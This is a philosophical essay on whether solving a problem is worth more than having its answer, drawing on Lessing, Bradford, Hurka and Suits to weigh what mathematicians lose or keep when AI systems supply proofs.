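In *Eine Duplik* ("A Rejoinder"), written in 1778 as part of a dispute about the Gospels, the German playwright and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God offering him a choice. God held all truth in one hand and in the other only the constant drive to look for it, on condition that the searcher would go wrong forever. Lessing wrote that he would humbly choose the search. He argued that people's powers grow through looking for truth, whereas possessing it makes them calm, lazy and proud.

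Lessing goes further than most mathematicians would. The mathematician on the island at least finished the proof, but Lessing's searcher never gets anything right. Lessing values the search because it makes our powers grow, and he thinks human perfection consists of that growth rather than anything it leads to.

Aristotle had taken the opposite view in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thought it reasonable that people who know spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still inquiring. The two papers in Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006) help explain why. In the first, Thomas Hurka describes Aristotle's distinction between activities that aim at something outside themselves and activities that don't. Driving to Toronto, for example, aims at getting there and ends when you arrive. Aristotle assumed such an activity gets its value from its goal. Contemplation has no further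 goal and can go on indefinitely. Inquiry looks more like the drive, since it ends when we find out what we wanted to know.

Aristotle and Lessing disagree less than they seem to. Aristotle's contemplators are active, because contemplating means thinking about what they know. Lessing objects to people who have the truth and do nothing with it. A geometer who reads the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture and spends a year thinking about why it works isn't lazy in Lessing's sense and does more than possess an answer. The remaining dispute is whether finding a truth adds anything to a life that already includes understanding it.

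### Bradford's theory of achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives the most detailed modern argument that difficulty and skill make solving good in itself. In *Achievement* (2015), she defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. The product may be a separate thing, such as a novel, or the activity itself, such as a musical performance.

It would be natural to think that an achievement is valuable because its product is. Bradford calls this the simple product view. She rejects it because being on top of Everest, for example, has almost no value in itself. A climber and a helicopter passenger both end up there, but only the climber has achieved anything. (The pilot is another matter. As Bradford notes in *Failure*, landing a helicopter there is so hard that only one person had done it, in 2005.)

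Bradford measures difficulty by how much effort a task takes the person doing it, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for someone with only one arm, though not for most adults. She counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise watching undemanding television for long enough would be harder than an exhausting climb. A difficult task must also take more of this intense effort than is average for its kind, so a marathon must meet a higher standard than a board game.

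Competence excludes flukes. If a beginner swings in the wrong direction and a passing bird drops the golf ball into the hole, the beginner hasn't achieved a hole-in-one. According to von Kriegstein's *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016), Bradford holds that people cause a product competently when they have enough justified, true beliefs about how their actions bring it about. She allows some luck, and counts the development of penicillin as an achievement.

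Bradford explains this value through perfectionism, the theory that using and developing our characteristic human capacities is good in itself. Competent work uses reason, which nearly every perfectionist since Aristotle has counted among these capacities. Bradford adds the will, our capacity to make an effort, so doing something difficult is good because it uses the will to a high degree. An achievement also combines will and reason in one process, and she thinks this unity adds more value, as Moore's principle about wholes allows. An achievement that produces a cure for cancer is better still, but the cure only adds to the value that all achievements share.

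Bradford's main example is a pair of novelists who write equally good books. Smith has the usual frustrations. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, suffers from mental illness, and finds the writing agonizing. Bradford thinks Jones's achievement is clearly greater, and since the novels are equally good, she concludes that the difference comes from the difficulty.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because we may admire Jones's courage without thinking that his misfortunes made writing the novel more valuable. The theory is also very egalitarian. As Hirji (2018) points out in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, it implies that a third grader's solution to a simple equation might be as great an achievement as a brilliant mathematician's new proof, if both try equally hard.

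### When the search fails

For Bradford, an achievement doesn't require reaching a goal, or even having one, partly because inventions and discoveries are often something nobody planned. A failure can be an achievement, and valuable for that reason, as long as the work was difficult and competent. Poincaré never found the series he was looking for, but his work on the three-body problem would easily qualify.

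But people usually think that failure is bad, and in her later paper Bradford tries to explain why. She now argues that our capacities have purposes. The purpose of our capacity for theoretical reasoning is to gain knowledge or understanding. Using it may produce knowledge, or it may produce no conclusion, in which case we miss something good but nothing bad has happened. Careful reasoning may also lead to a false belief, and she argues that this is bad in itself.

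For example, a mathematician who gave up on the four color theorem missed something good. Alfred Kempe, who believed for years that he had proved it, was worse off in one respect, even though his work was clever and others later built on it. Lessing's bargain also looks worse on this account, because his searcher would keep exercising reason and will, which is good, but would arrive at one false belief after another.

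Failure in action works in a similar way. Many goals are to do one thing rather than another. One of Bradford's runners wants to finish a marathon at least as fast as last year, rather than slower. If she is slower, she fails. If a tornado stops the race, she doesn't succeed, but she hasn't failed either. A mathematician who wanted to be first rather than second fails when a rival publishes earlier, while one who only wanted to find a proof can carry on.

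### Why a trivial goal can be worth reaching

Games are a good test of whether a process can be valuable apart from its result, because the result is usually worth nothing. Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" in *The Grasshopper* (1978). His full definition has three conditions. Players aim at a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. They follow rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there. They accept these rules because the rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine meets the first two conditions but isn't playing.

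In a dialogue from the book that appears in Broadview Press's *Philosophizing About Games*, one man wants to get to a place called C to hear a concert and can't understand why he mustn't go through B. The other man enjoys trying to get from A to C before Robinson does without going through B. Somebody has evidently mistaken the concertgoer for a runner. A patient waiting for a drug is like the concertgoer, because he wants the result and the rules of the race give him no reason to take a longer route to it.

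Hurka uses this definition to argue that playing a good game is valuable in two ways. First, the goal and the rules make the game difficult, and he thinks difficult activities are good in themselves. Second, people who play for the love of it choose the game because it is difficult. If difficulty is good, he argues, loving it for its own sake is a further good, just as it is good to be pleased by another person's happiness.

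His reason for valuing difficulty differs from Bradford's. He thinks the experience machine shows that we value a rational connection to reality, which we have through knowledge, when our beliefs fit the world, and through achievement, when we make the world fit our goals. He considers both more valuable when their parts form a complex structure. To illustrate this, he gives each goal a person reaches one unit of value, plus one more for every other goal they reached as a means to it.

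Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem by using two lemmas, and proves each lemma by using two smaller results. The four smaller results are worth 1 each. Each lemma is worth 3, because two results led to it, and the theorem is worth 7, because six did. The total is

4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17,

whereas seven unrelated results would be worth only 7. If the final step fails, the theorem and its 7 units drop out and 10 remain. So Hurka agrees with Bradford that a failed search can be valuable, but in his model reaching the goal makes the search itself better.

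The numbers are only an illustration. Hurka uses the same sum to value knowledge, adding a unit to a truth's value for each other truth it explains. A reader who grasps how the parts of a theory explain one another can therefore have as much of the good of knowledge as the theory's discoverer, whose only advantage is the achievement.

John Tasioulas replies in the second paper that the main good in games is play, not achievement. According to *Games and the Good Life*, he thinks playing a game must already be good in some way before doing well at it can be worth anything. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen finds much of the value in the aesthetic experiences players have as they struggle. Hurka (2022) accepts that these experiences are valuable but doubts they matter as much as Nguyen thinks. If Tasioulas or Nguyen is right, a mathematician who finds no fun or beauty in a problem gains much less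 from solving it than Hurka supposes.

Even Hurka doesn't think the process is usually worth more than the result. He argues that producing something good makes an activity better in itself, and that we should therefore admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. So a chemist who finds a life-saving drug has done something better than a chess player who worked equally hard, partly because of what the chemist found.

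### Making a problem harder than it needs to be

If difficulty adds value, we seem to have a reason to make everything harder. Bradford's example is washing clothes in a basin with a washboard. She points out that people bake their own bread and brew their own beer when they could easily buy better, so the idea that difficulty is worth choosing is less strange than it sounds. But she thinks we shouldn't do all our laundry by hand, since we could spend the time on more valuable achievements.

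Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) describes a more troubling case, in which a researcher ignores all earlier studies and so finds a cure for cancer years later than necessary. Bradford would answer that the extra difficulty made the achievement more valuable, but that the suffering caused by the delay matters far more. Even so, it seems odd to give the researcher any extra credit.

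In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019), Ian Dunkle imagines a writer who injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under his skin before writing an essay. Bradford can reply that the pain would normally make him write less competently. But if he writes just as well, her theory implies that the injection made the essay a greater achievement, which hardly anyone would accept.

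Dunkle's solution is to call a task difficult if it would take the average competitor more effort than tasks of that kind usually do. Other writers don't inject themselves, so the pain of doing so doesn't add to the difficulty of writing. If most writers did, it would. Dunkle accepts this because the rules of baseball are just as arbitrary, and they help to make a good hit an achievement.

Another solution is to keep Bradford's focus on the person but discount wasted effort. In *Effort and Achievement* (2017), von Kriegstein argues that continuing with a strategy after deciding it won't work adds nothing to an achievement, because it overcomes no obstacle. Failed attempts do add to it if the person had some reason to make them, because getting past them is part of what made the goal hard to reach. This fits research well. A mathematician's dead ends add to the achievement if they seemed worth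 trying at the time, but refusing to look up a well-known lemma does not.

### Success without effort

On Bradford's account, a great violinist who plays a Paganini caprice without effort achieves nothing of value by playing it, and an amateur who struggles through the same piece may achieve more. Bradford accepts this, saying that the performance would be an achievement for most violinists but not for this one. She could add that the violinist's real achievement was the years of practice.

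Hirji replies that the performance must count for something too, because a violinist who injures a wrist just before the concert has achieved less than one who plays. She also thinks the ease is part of the achievement, since it shows how completely the violinist has mastered the instrument. Aristotle similarly thought that a person who does the right thing gladly is better than one who has to struggle against temptation, even though the struggle takes more willpower.

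The same problem comes up in mathematics. Philosophical Disquisitions describes its writer plodding through problems as a student while a friend found short, elegant solutions. The writer always regarded the friend's solutions as the greater achievement, although his own took more work. Apparently the elegant solutions weren't harder for the friend to find, though they may be harder in general.

Von Kriegstein explains such cases well by saying that we are admiring the friend's ability and mistaking it for achievement. He thinks the effort that matters most is the share of their mental and physical resources that people use. If one political donor gives 31 million dollars, which is 1% of what they own, and another gives 2,500 dollars, which is 50%, the second has made the greater effort in this sense. By the same measure, proving a simple theorem would be a greater achievement for von Kriegstein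 than for the mathematician John Nash if von Kriegstein had to work harder at it. But he also recognizes an ordinary sense in which Nash achieved far more, and suspects that a full account must include both senses.

Dunkle thinks ability doesn't fully explain how great an achievement is. He imagines Helga, a painter whose most original picture comes to her unusually easily, and Liam, who has developed the same patient way of working but never paints anything as good. Helga seems to have achieved more, and the effort of becoming a good painter can't explain this, because Liam may have had worse habits to overcome. On Dunkle's account, her picture is a great achievement because other painters would have found it so hard to make.

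This improves on Bradford's verdict, but measuring difficulty by competitors has its own problems. Choi's *The Nature of Achievement* describes a mother who, with average skill and some luck, finds a scribbled notebook that her son has hidden extremely well. Most people would have found this very hard, but it's hardly an achievement. Choi proposes that an achievement must be more valuable than most of what other people achieve, or could achieve, in the same field. That makes the product important again. It also makes achievements depend even more on what other people can do, which may change if they can all get proofs from AI.

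### Obstacles that prevent good work

Hirji's main objection concerns the wrong kind of difficulty. She adapts a story from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own* about two equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England, William and Judith. William goes to school and then to the London theatre, and writes classics. Judith's family keeps her busy with housework and marries her off against her will. She teaches herself from her brother's books and writes mediocre sonnets on scraps of paper.

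On Bradford's theory, Judith's achievement is more valuable in itself than William's if she had to try harder. The theory even implies that her achievement would have been less valuable if she had had an easier life and written much better poetry. Bradford can reply that Judith's determination is remarkable, and that William's poems add value of another kind. But this reply misses that the story is sad because Judith never had the chance to write as well as she could.

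Hirji therefore distinguishes difficulties that belong to an activity from those that get in its way. William struggles with his verses, while Judith mostly struggles to find time to write any. Instead of requiring difficulty, Hirji requires that an achievement test the limits of some valuable human capacity, such as will, creativity, theoretical or practical reason, or physical ability. By this standard, Judith's sonnets are a great achievement of will but a poor one of creativity.

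She admits that "testing the limits" is vague, and she doesn't give a final list of capacities. Her account also doesn't always settle which of two achievements is greater overall. But it fits our judgments about the cases better than a theory on which only will and competence count, and it matters a good deal for research. The difficulty of seeing why a theorem is true is part of mathematics, whereas the difficulty of getting a paper, or of having no one to ask about an unfamiliar subject, is mostly an obstacle. Someone who values solving for its own sake can therefore welcome a tool that removes such obstacles, even if it makes research easier.

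Hirji also weakens the contrast between solving a problem and having the answer, by arguing that some capacities are fully used only if the work turns out well. A talented scientist who would have discovered a cure if a jealous colleague hadn't contaminated the samples has not fully realized her ability as a scientist. If this is right, part of the value of solving depends on reaching a good answer, and Lessing was wrong to think that the search could keep all its value without one.

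### Difficult and evil

Some wicked projects are difficult and take great skill. An elaborate art theft is clearly an achievement in the ordinary sense, and Bradford sees no principled way to count it as one while excluding the worst crimes. Her theory therefore seems to imply that there was something good about a genocide because it was hard to organize.

According to von Kriegstein's review, Bradford considers saying that achievements are valuable only if their aims aren't bad, but she finds this "schoolmarmish" because it would make even a brilliant practical joke worthless. She prefers to say that the process keeps its value, but the evil result has negative value and combining the two adds further negative value, so the total is nearly always negative. Von Kriegstein objects that a sufficiently difficult crime could still be good overall, the conclusion she was trying to avoid.

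Hurka has a simpler answer for anyone who dislikes the idea of good in evil achievements. They can say that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral. His argument about games still works, since putting a ball in a hole is harmless, and it would also cover nearly all of pure mathematics. The restriction would exclude a chemist's ingenious work on a new nerve gas. This is a small concession, but it is another way in which the value of the search depends on what people are searching for.

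### Explaining the same judgments without final value

All these arguments rely on people's judgments about imaginary cases, so they are only as strong as the reasons for trusting those judgments. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person, so they need to explain why difficulty seems good as well. Crisp (2006) argues in *Hedonism Reconsidered* that philosophers have dismissed hedonism too quickly.

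Part of the explanation is that people usually enjoy achieving things. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) review evidence that the same outcome can be more rewarding when we have worked harder for it, and that people sometimes choose an option because it takes effort. Practical Ethics adds that aiming directly at enjoyment often fails, so someone who aims at achievement may end up enjoying life more, and could easily come to believe that the achievement was what mattered.

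For a hedonist, the years on the island were good if the mathematician enjoyed them. If Jones got no pleasure from his novel, writing it did not benefit him, however much it benefited his readers. The hedonist must also accept that life on the experience machine could be as good as it feels. Bradford thinks this is what is wrong with hedonism, since it has no way to distinguish a real achievement from the experience of one. The hedonist can ask in return whether anybody would want a life full of achievements but without enjoyment.

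A pure instrumentalist, who thinks solving is valuable only for what it leads to, can give a different explanation. Effort usually produces something useful, builds skill and shows other people whom they can rely on. Communities therefore benefit from praising it, and children learn to admire it long before they ask why. People then go on admiring it even when nothing comes of it, as in the island case. This explanation fits our judgments about needless difficulty particularly well. We admire someone who trains with heavy weights but not someone who injects capsaicin before writing, and normally only the training does any good.

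This explanation makes the judgments less reliable as evidence, but it doesn't show that they are false. Practical Ethics concedes this about the suggestion that valuing achievement helped our ancestors survive. A similar explanation would account for why we value friendship, and few people would conclude that friends matter only because they are useful. The instrumentalist also has trouble explaining why some people, such as amateur chess players, think an activity is worth doing well even when they know nothing will come of it, though a hedonist can say that they enjoy it.

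These theories often support the same choices, because people who are good at solving problems tend to enjoy it and learn from it. They differ in the case of a mathematician who is close to proving a theorem that nobody needs, has nothing left to learn from it, and has come to hate the work. A hedonist or an instrumentalist would see no reason to finish the proof. Bradford would see some reason to, though she thinks duties to other people, or a better project, would often outweigh it.

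## Whether solving has a point when the answer is already known

Someone searching for lost keys stops when a friend hands them over. Searching further would take as much effort as before, but it would be absurd. A mathematician may be in the same position when an AI system proves the theorem they were working on. People solve problems because they want the answer, so if they can get it without doing the work, the work may lose its purpose, however difficult and skilful it is.

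This dependence objection grants that solving is good in itself, but adds that people may be able to have that good only while they also want something else. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) reports that the mathematicians he talks to seem to worry less about jobs than about how AI will change the experience of doing mathematics. They love getting lost in a problem, and motivation is hard to find when ChatGPT can give the answer in seconds.

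### Wanting an end in order to have something to do

We usually think that a means gets its value from the end it serves. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Frankfurt (2009) starts from this view and argues that an end also gets value from the means to it. Final ends, the things we want for their own sake, are useful because they give us work that matters to us. Without them, we would have nothing worthwhile to do and our lives would be empty. On this view, a famous open problem serves mathematicians partly by keeping them purposefully busy for decades. If an AI company solves it, they get the solution they wanted but lose the work of looking for it.

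But wanting an end only for the sake of the work can be self-defeating. Landau (1995), in *The Paradox of the End*, argues that once we realize we want an end only to give our efforts a point, the end stops seeming important, and then the efforts seem aimless too. He rewrites the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a block of marble uphill forever, so that one day the block stays at the top. Sisyphus is jubilant at first, but he gradually becomes restless, pushes the block down the hill himself and starts again. A mathematician who ignored a published proof just to stay busy would be doing much the same.

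Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, offers a solution by separating the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it. In his example, a teenager called Kate wants a career but doesn't know which, and she chooses surgery because she needs to choose something. Years later she pursues surgery for its own sake, no longer because of that need. Someone could likewise take up number theory to have a subject to devote themselves to, and come to care about the primes without deceiving themselves.

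This doesn't give a reason to keep working on a particular problem once its answer is known, though. Schmidtz also points out that a means becomes pointless when its end disappears. If Kate wants her patients to be well and a pill cures them all, she has no reason to operate. A number theorist who mainly wants to know whether a conjecture is true should welcome the AI's proof, set aside the half-finished lemmas and look for another goal. Most people could bear that once in a career, but it would be much harder if it happened every few months.

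A blog post, *The Trouble with Instrumentalism* (2018), challenges the assumption that activities need a further goal. It describes a New York dining club whose members asked each guest, after the meal, "How do you justify your existence?" The post replies that nobody needs to justify watching an entertaining film or playing a challenging game by what it leads to. That seems right, but solving a problem, unlike watching a film, requires trying to get something, so even people who do it for the love of it need an answer to aim at. Judging by games, they need not want that answer for any other reason.

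### Suits's utopia

Bernard Suits, whose definition of a game came up in connection with achievement, ends *The Grasshopper* in a utopia where machines supply whatever people ask for and every scientific question has been answered. Suits argues that playing games would be the only worthwhile activity there. One of his utopians still wants to be a scientist. He could get any answer from the computers, but he would rather find it himself, just as someone who enjoys crosswords would rather not see the solution. Suits counts this kind of research as playing a game.

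Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a disturbing vision in which the utopians come to feel that life is hardly worth living if it consists only of games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those made by machines and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again, and they eventually ban the computers.

Suits published this in 1978, and it now looks less far-fetched. According to *Math after AI* (2026), a mathematician named Weinreich has called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics" and wants departments to give more weight to papers written without AI. A department may do so without any delusion, because it thinks such papers are better evidence of what their authors understand.

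Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, argue that Suits's utopians couldn't play games by his own definitions. He held that the rules of a game forbid more efficient means, and he defined efficiency as using as little as possible of a limited resource. In utopia nothing is limited, so no rule could make anyone inefficient. They suggest adopting Thomas Hurka's amendment, under which players accept the rules because the rules make the activity difficult. A hole-in-one from a long way off is difficult even if golf balls and time are unlimited. Likewise, proving a theorem with pencil and paper stays difficult however many proofs machines can supply.

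### Trying to win without needing to

C. Thi Nguyen separates the aim of a game from the purpose of playing it to explain how people can try hard for something they don't much want. De Toffoli and Duede borrow his example of Twister, a party game in which players put their hands and feet on coloured spots and try not to fall over. The purpose is to laugh when everyone falls, but falling is funny only if the players were really trying to stay up. So they take on an aim that they will drop when the game ends. This answers Landau's paradox, since people can be absorbed in an aim for a while even though they know it doesn't matter otherwise.

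One way to tell what people want from a problem is to offer them the solution. Those who want the truth will accept it, while those who want the struggle will turn it down. The dependence objection is right about the first group but wrong about the second. Many mathematicians want both to some degree, so an AI proof gives them the truth but takes away the struggle of finding it.

However, a hard theorem may take ten years to prove, and someone working on it with the proof available at any moment would have to decide against looking every time the work went badly. In the fraction experiment, people gave up more readily after they had been able to ask for answers. Players of games need less willpower because they agree on rules and watch each other.

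Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet Srivastava (2026) observes in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* that more people play chess now than ever, and that they use the programs as teachers and sparring partners. Neither player may consult a program during a tournament game. Spectators want to know which of the two people will win that day, and they can't get that answer from a program.

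In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) recall "centaur" chess tournaments, in which each side was a human and a computer working together. Before long, teams tended to lose when the human overruled the computer, and such tournaments became rare. People still play chess against each other, but the search for the best move is now largely left to computers.

Mathematics has contests of this kind too. The organizers of the International Mathematical Olympiad have all the solutions before the students sit down, and the students don't find solving the problems pointless. But research is different, because nobody supervises it and a theorem stays proved, whereas every chess game starts afresh. The history of chess is good evidence that people will go on solving mathematical puzzles and competing at them, but much weaker evidence about whether they will spend years on a question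 that a machine has settled.

### Whether mathematics is a game

Mathematicians often describe their work as play. An essay in Boston Review quotes Pierre Deligne, who said on winning the Abel Prize that he chose the career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". The essay also rejects a popular argument that AI will solve mathematics because it solved Go and both are games. Even if mathematics is a game, what is true of one game need not be true of another. Although the argument is flawed, its conclusion has since gained support. The essay described a million-line machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis as many mathematicians' nightmare, and later that year Alpöge released a far longer one.

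De Toffoli and Duede think that mathematicians who respond to AI by saying they will "keep playing" are conceding more than they need to. They deny that mathematics is a game, since it also involves developing concepts, asking new questions and educating people. Srivastava adds that the value of a chess game lies in playing it, whereas a theorem has content that matters beyond the person who proved it.

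Deligne can still be right about how the work feels. On Hurka's version of the definition, whether people are playing a game depends on why they accept limits on their methods. A researcher who uses every available means to find out why a theorem holds is not playing a game, however enjoyable the work is. If the same researcher switches off the AI to keep the challenge, the work becomes a game, even if every line of algebra is the same. AI could therefore turn part of mathematics into a game without anyone working differently. The rest stays serious because people still lack something they want to know.

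### The question that an answer closes

The philosopher Jane Friedman argues that people shouldn't keep inquiring into a question while they believe they have its answer. For example, a traveller who has just read on the departure board that the train leaves at noon shouldn't keep wondering when it leaves. This norm makes the dependence objection more precise but also limits it, because the norm applies to one question at a time.

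Once the Riemann hypothesis is proved, mathematicians will have no reason to ask whether it is true, but they can still ask why it is true or whether a hundred-page proof exists. Srivastava imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Number theorists would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important.

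Critics of Friedman's norm point out that people sensibly check a stove they know they turned off. Mathematicians seem to do something similar when they reprove theorems. Gauss, for example, kept looking for new proofs of the reciprocity law. But Friedman can reply that Gauss was by then asking a different question, how to extend the law to higher powers.

Yehuda Rav was more pessimistic in 1999. According to Weatherall and Wolfson's *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), he imagined an oracle that could reveal whether any mathematical statement is true, and thought it would doom mathematics. New concepts and methods come from the search for proofs, and people might stop searching if they had the oracle. Friedman's norm suggests that they needn't stop, because the oracle wouldn't explain why any statement is true. Rav would be right only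 if people needed to doubt a theorem before they would look for the reason it is true, and Gauss evidently didn't need to.

Wanting to know why a theorem holds gives people a reason to search only until they have a good explanation, which could also come from an AI system.

### Whether being first should matter

Friedman's norm concerns what the inquirer knows, so a student who hasn't read the solution to a problem can properly inquire into it even if everyone else knows the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, defended a similar attitude in *Joy in Discovery* (2008). He quotes Lagrange's remark that Newton was the most fortunate of geniuses, because there is only one system of the world to establish. If only the first discoverer can have the joy of discovery, Newton left much less of it for later physicists.

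Yudkowsky thinks the joy of discovery shouldn't depend on being first. The universe is probably so large that somebody somewhere already knows the answer to any question we can answer. If that spoiled our discoveries, nobody could enjoy one. He concludes that we should stop worrying about what other people know, since something we can't explain is still a mystery to us.

This works well for wonder. Nobody enjoys an eclipse less because the Babylonians saw eclipses too. But it doesn't help with the keys, because we can easily look up a published proof and can't get a distant alien's. The dependence objection is about how easily we could get the answer, which matters even to someone who doesn't mind being second.

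Wanting to be first to prove a theorem can still make sense even if aliens proved it long ago. The aliens gave people on Earth nothing, so the first person here to prove it still gives everyone else something they didn't have. Jacob Tsimerman's love of being first may therefore be partly a wish to contribute. If an AI publishes the proof first, mathematicians can no longer make that contribution, even if they still feel wonder at the result.

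### Who has achieved what

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe an "achievement gap" that automation can create, in which good results keep coming but people contribute too little to count them as their own achievements. It is the reverse of the responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems responsible.

Getting a proof by typing a request for one is no great achievement, like reaching the top of Everest by helicopter. Kontorovich asks why a university would hire someone whose long list of papers came from pushing buttons. In his experience, a difficult piece of mathematics takes three to five years to absorb, and listeners can tell within three to five minutes of a job talk that a candidate hasn't done so.

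But some people do much more than type a request. They may choose the problem, notice that the system has gone wrong or suggest another approach, and they can take credit for as much as they contribute. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) divides the human contribution to understanding an AI-assisted proof among those who build the tools, those who use them to solve the problem, and those who understand the solution and help others to understand it. The builders of a system that proves a famous conjecture about primes have achieved something extraordinary in engineering, but neither they nor the people who ran it have necessarily discovered anything about primes.

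Explaining an AI's proof can easily be an achievement, even though the theorem is already certain. The number theorists who worked out how the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis goes did difficult, skilled work and produced an account that nobody had before.

People can also achieve a great deal by finding a new proof of a known theorem. The prime number theorem gives the approximate number of primes below any large number. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin proved it in 1896 using the calculus of complex numbers. Half a century later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found proofs without this calculus, which many experts had thought impossible. Selberg's part in this work helped win him a Fields Medal in 1950.

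Most second proofs are much more modest. Koberda recommends that students try to reconstruct, unaided, an argument that an AI helped them understand a few days earlier. No journal will publish a successful reconstruction, but on Gwen Bradford's theory it may still be an achievement if it took the student enough effort. It is less likely to count as one on a theory that compares people with their competitors.

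### Whether mathematics has value only in human minds

Some mathematicians argued in 2026 that AI proofs have no value until people engage with them. In the dialogue with Koberda, Kontorovich says that a vast database of correct, well-written theorems would be worthless if it existed only in data centers. He compares it to thousands of moving stories that an AI writes and nobody reads, and asks who would pay the electricity bill. If he is right, AI proofs can't make human mathematicians pointless, because the proofs depend on mathematicians for their value.

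*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) likewise holds that papers written without human understanding have little mathematical value to us, even if they prove important propositions. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) goes further and defines mathematics as a human practice, so that it ends when humans stop doing it. But a definition can't settle what is valuable. If machines kept proving theorems after people stopped, we could decline to call it mathematics and still want the results.

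In Koberda's more careful version, a theorem that sits unread in a library has potential value, which becomes actual when people understand, use or teach it. He also sees the difficulty with Kontorovich's view, which is that an AI might use a theorem from the data center to develop a technology that benefits people who have never heard of the theorem. He resists this objection by adding the premise that people must keep enough understanding to judge what machines do. That is a good reason to train mathematicians, but in adding it he concedes that the unread theorem was useful.

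The Oxford mathematician András Juhász makes the same point outside the dialogue. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he notes that researchers have applied several branches of mathematics to detecting and treating cancer. A patient benefits from a better scan whether or not anyone in the hospital understands the theorem behind it. The claim that all mathematical value is in human minds is therefore false for mathematics that people can use, though it is plausible for a theorem with no application, which seems to be valuable to us only when someone sees why it is true.

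*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) warns against basing the value of intellectual life on the claim that knowledge needs human contributors. It proposes other foundations instead, including human flourishing and the duty to pass understanding on to later generations. These would hold even if machines did everything better. They also don't require people to find the proofs themselves, since one generation can pass on what it has only read.

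### Destroying the textbooks

If solving a problem were always worth more than having the answer, we would have a reason to destroy textbooks so that each generation could discover calculus for itself. This would be like pushing the stone down in order to have a hill to climb, as Sisyphus does in Landau's version. Almost nobody would accept it. Engineers need calculus, and students who had to reinvent it would spend their careers reaching a point they now reach at 18, which would leave them less chance of finding anything new.

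People can struggle with a solved problem without anyone destroying the solution. They can choose not to read it, which takes nothing away from anyone else and lets them look it up if they give up. The topologist R. L. Moore, for example, taught this way for decades at the University of Texas. He gave his students definitions and theorems, forbade them to look anything up and made them find the proofs. Several became leading mathematicians, although he also selected his students carefully.

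Juhász compares mathematicians who would keep AI away from certain problems with a coachman who, on seeing the first cars, insists that the real goal of travel is the journey. The coachman is wrong about his passengers, who want to arrive, but he would be right about hikers. Juhász also argues that either the public would benefit from the solutions, in which case excluding AI harms the public, or the problems are unimportant. This leaves out problems that are worth working on for what they teach, such as school exercises. Still, people who value the work of solving a problem can do it themselves without keeping AI away from it.

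In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for catching people who prefer the present state of things merely because they are used to it. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test asks whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they need a reason to believe that the present amount is about right. Suppose a mathematician objects to an AI adding a thousand solutions to those already known. Removing a thousand old solutions would give people more to discover, but the same mathematician would surely object to that as well. The mathematician then needs a reason to believe that the number of solutions known in 2025 was about right.

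One possible reason is that people have staked years of work on particular open problems, while nobody has staked anything on the old solutions being lost. Sudden change would do these people real harm, but that would not make open problems better than solved ones for students who haven't yet chosen a problem. A stronger reason is that the old solutions came with people who understood them, so losing one would destroy understanding, while an unexplained AI proof might add none and might also discourage people from looking for the explanation. This reason passes the test, but it implies that understanding is what should be protected, and it gives no grounds for objecting to solutions that come with good explanations.

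People can reasonably value a struggle they have chosen, even when they could look up the answer, and they can reasonably regret losing the motive that an open question gave them. But they cannot defend the broader claim that a problem is better left open just so that people can search for its answer.

The wish to be first is harder to protect, because every solution, whether a person or an AI finds it, disappoints someone else who hoped to find it first. After Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, no other mathematician could be the first to prove it, but hardly anyone wishes he had withheld the proof.

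## When to let AI deliver the answer

Keeping a problem open only so that people can search for its answer is hard to justify, but that doesn't mean people should hand over every problem as soon as AI can solve it. Delegating a research task to an AI system usually brings the answer sooner, but people may miss out on some of the by-products, understanding and skill they would have gained from doing the work themselves. How much that matters varies greatly from one problem to another.

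### A sum for comparing two ways of solving a problem

We can write the value of solving a problem as a sum:

value = answer + by-products + understanding + skill + final value of solving

The sum is useful for comparison, but it isn't a measurement. Nobody has a unit that covers both lives saved and insights gained, and the terms overlap because understanding often leads to by-products. G. E. Moore would have objected to adding the terms at all, because he thought a whole could be worth more than its parts added together.

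Still, to choose between two ways of solving a problem, we only have to compare the terms that differ. Suppose people and an AI system would reach the same answer, the people would take *d* years longer, and the answer does good worth *g* each year. Human-led research is worth the wait only if the additional by-products, understanding, skill and final value it provides are together worth more than *g* × *d*.

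Take a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year, and suppose human-led research would take three years longer to find it. The delay costs 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 lives. Hardly anyone would think that the final value of some chemists' work could outweigh that. By-products are a more serious candidate, because they can save lives too. If the longer search taught chemists enough to bring forward a second, equally good treatment by more than three years, it would save more people than it cost. But chemists could also study the AI's treatment once they had it, so only the lessons they couldn't learn in any other way would count. (The comparison assumes that the treatment goes through the same clinical trials either way. Saving three years by skipping the trials would be a quite different gamble.)

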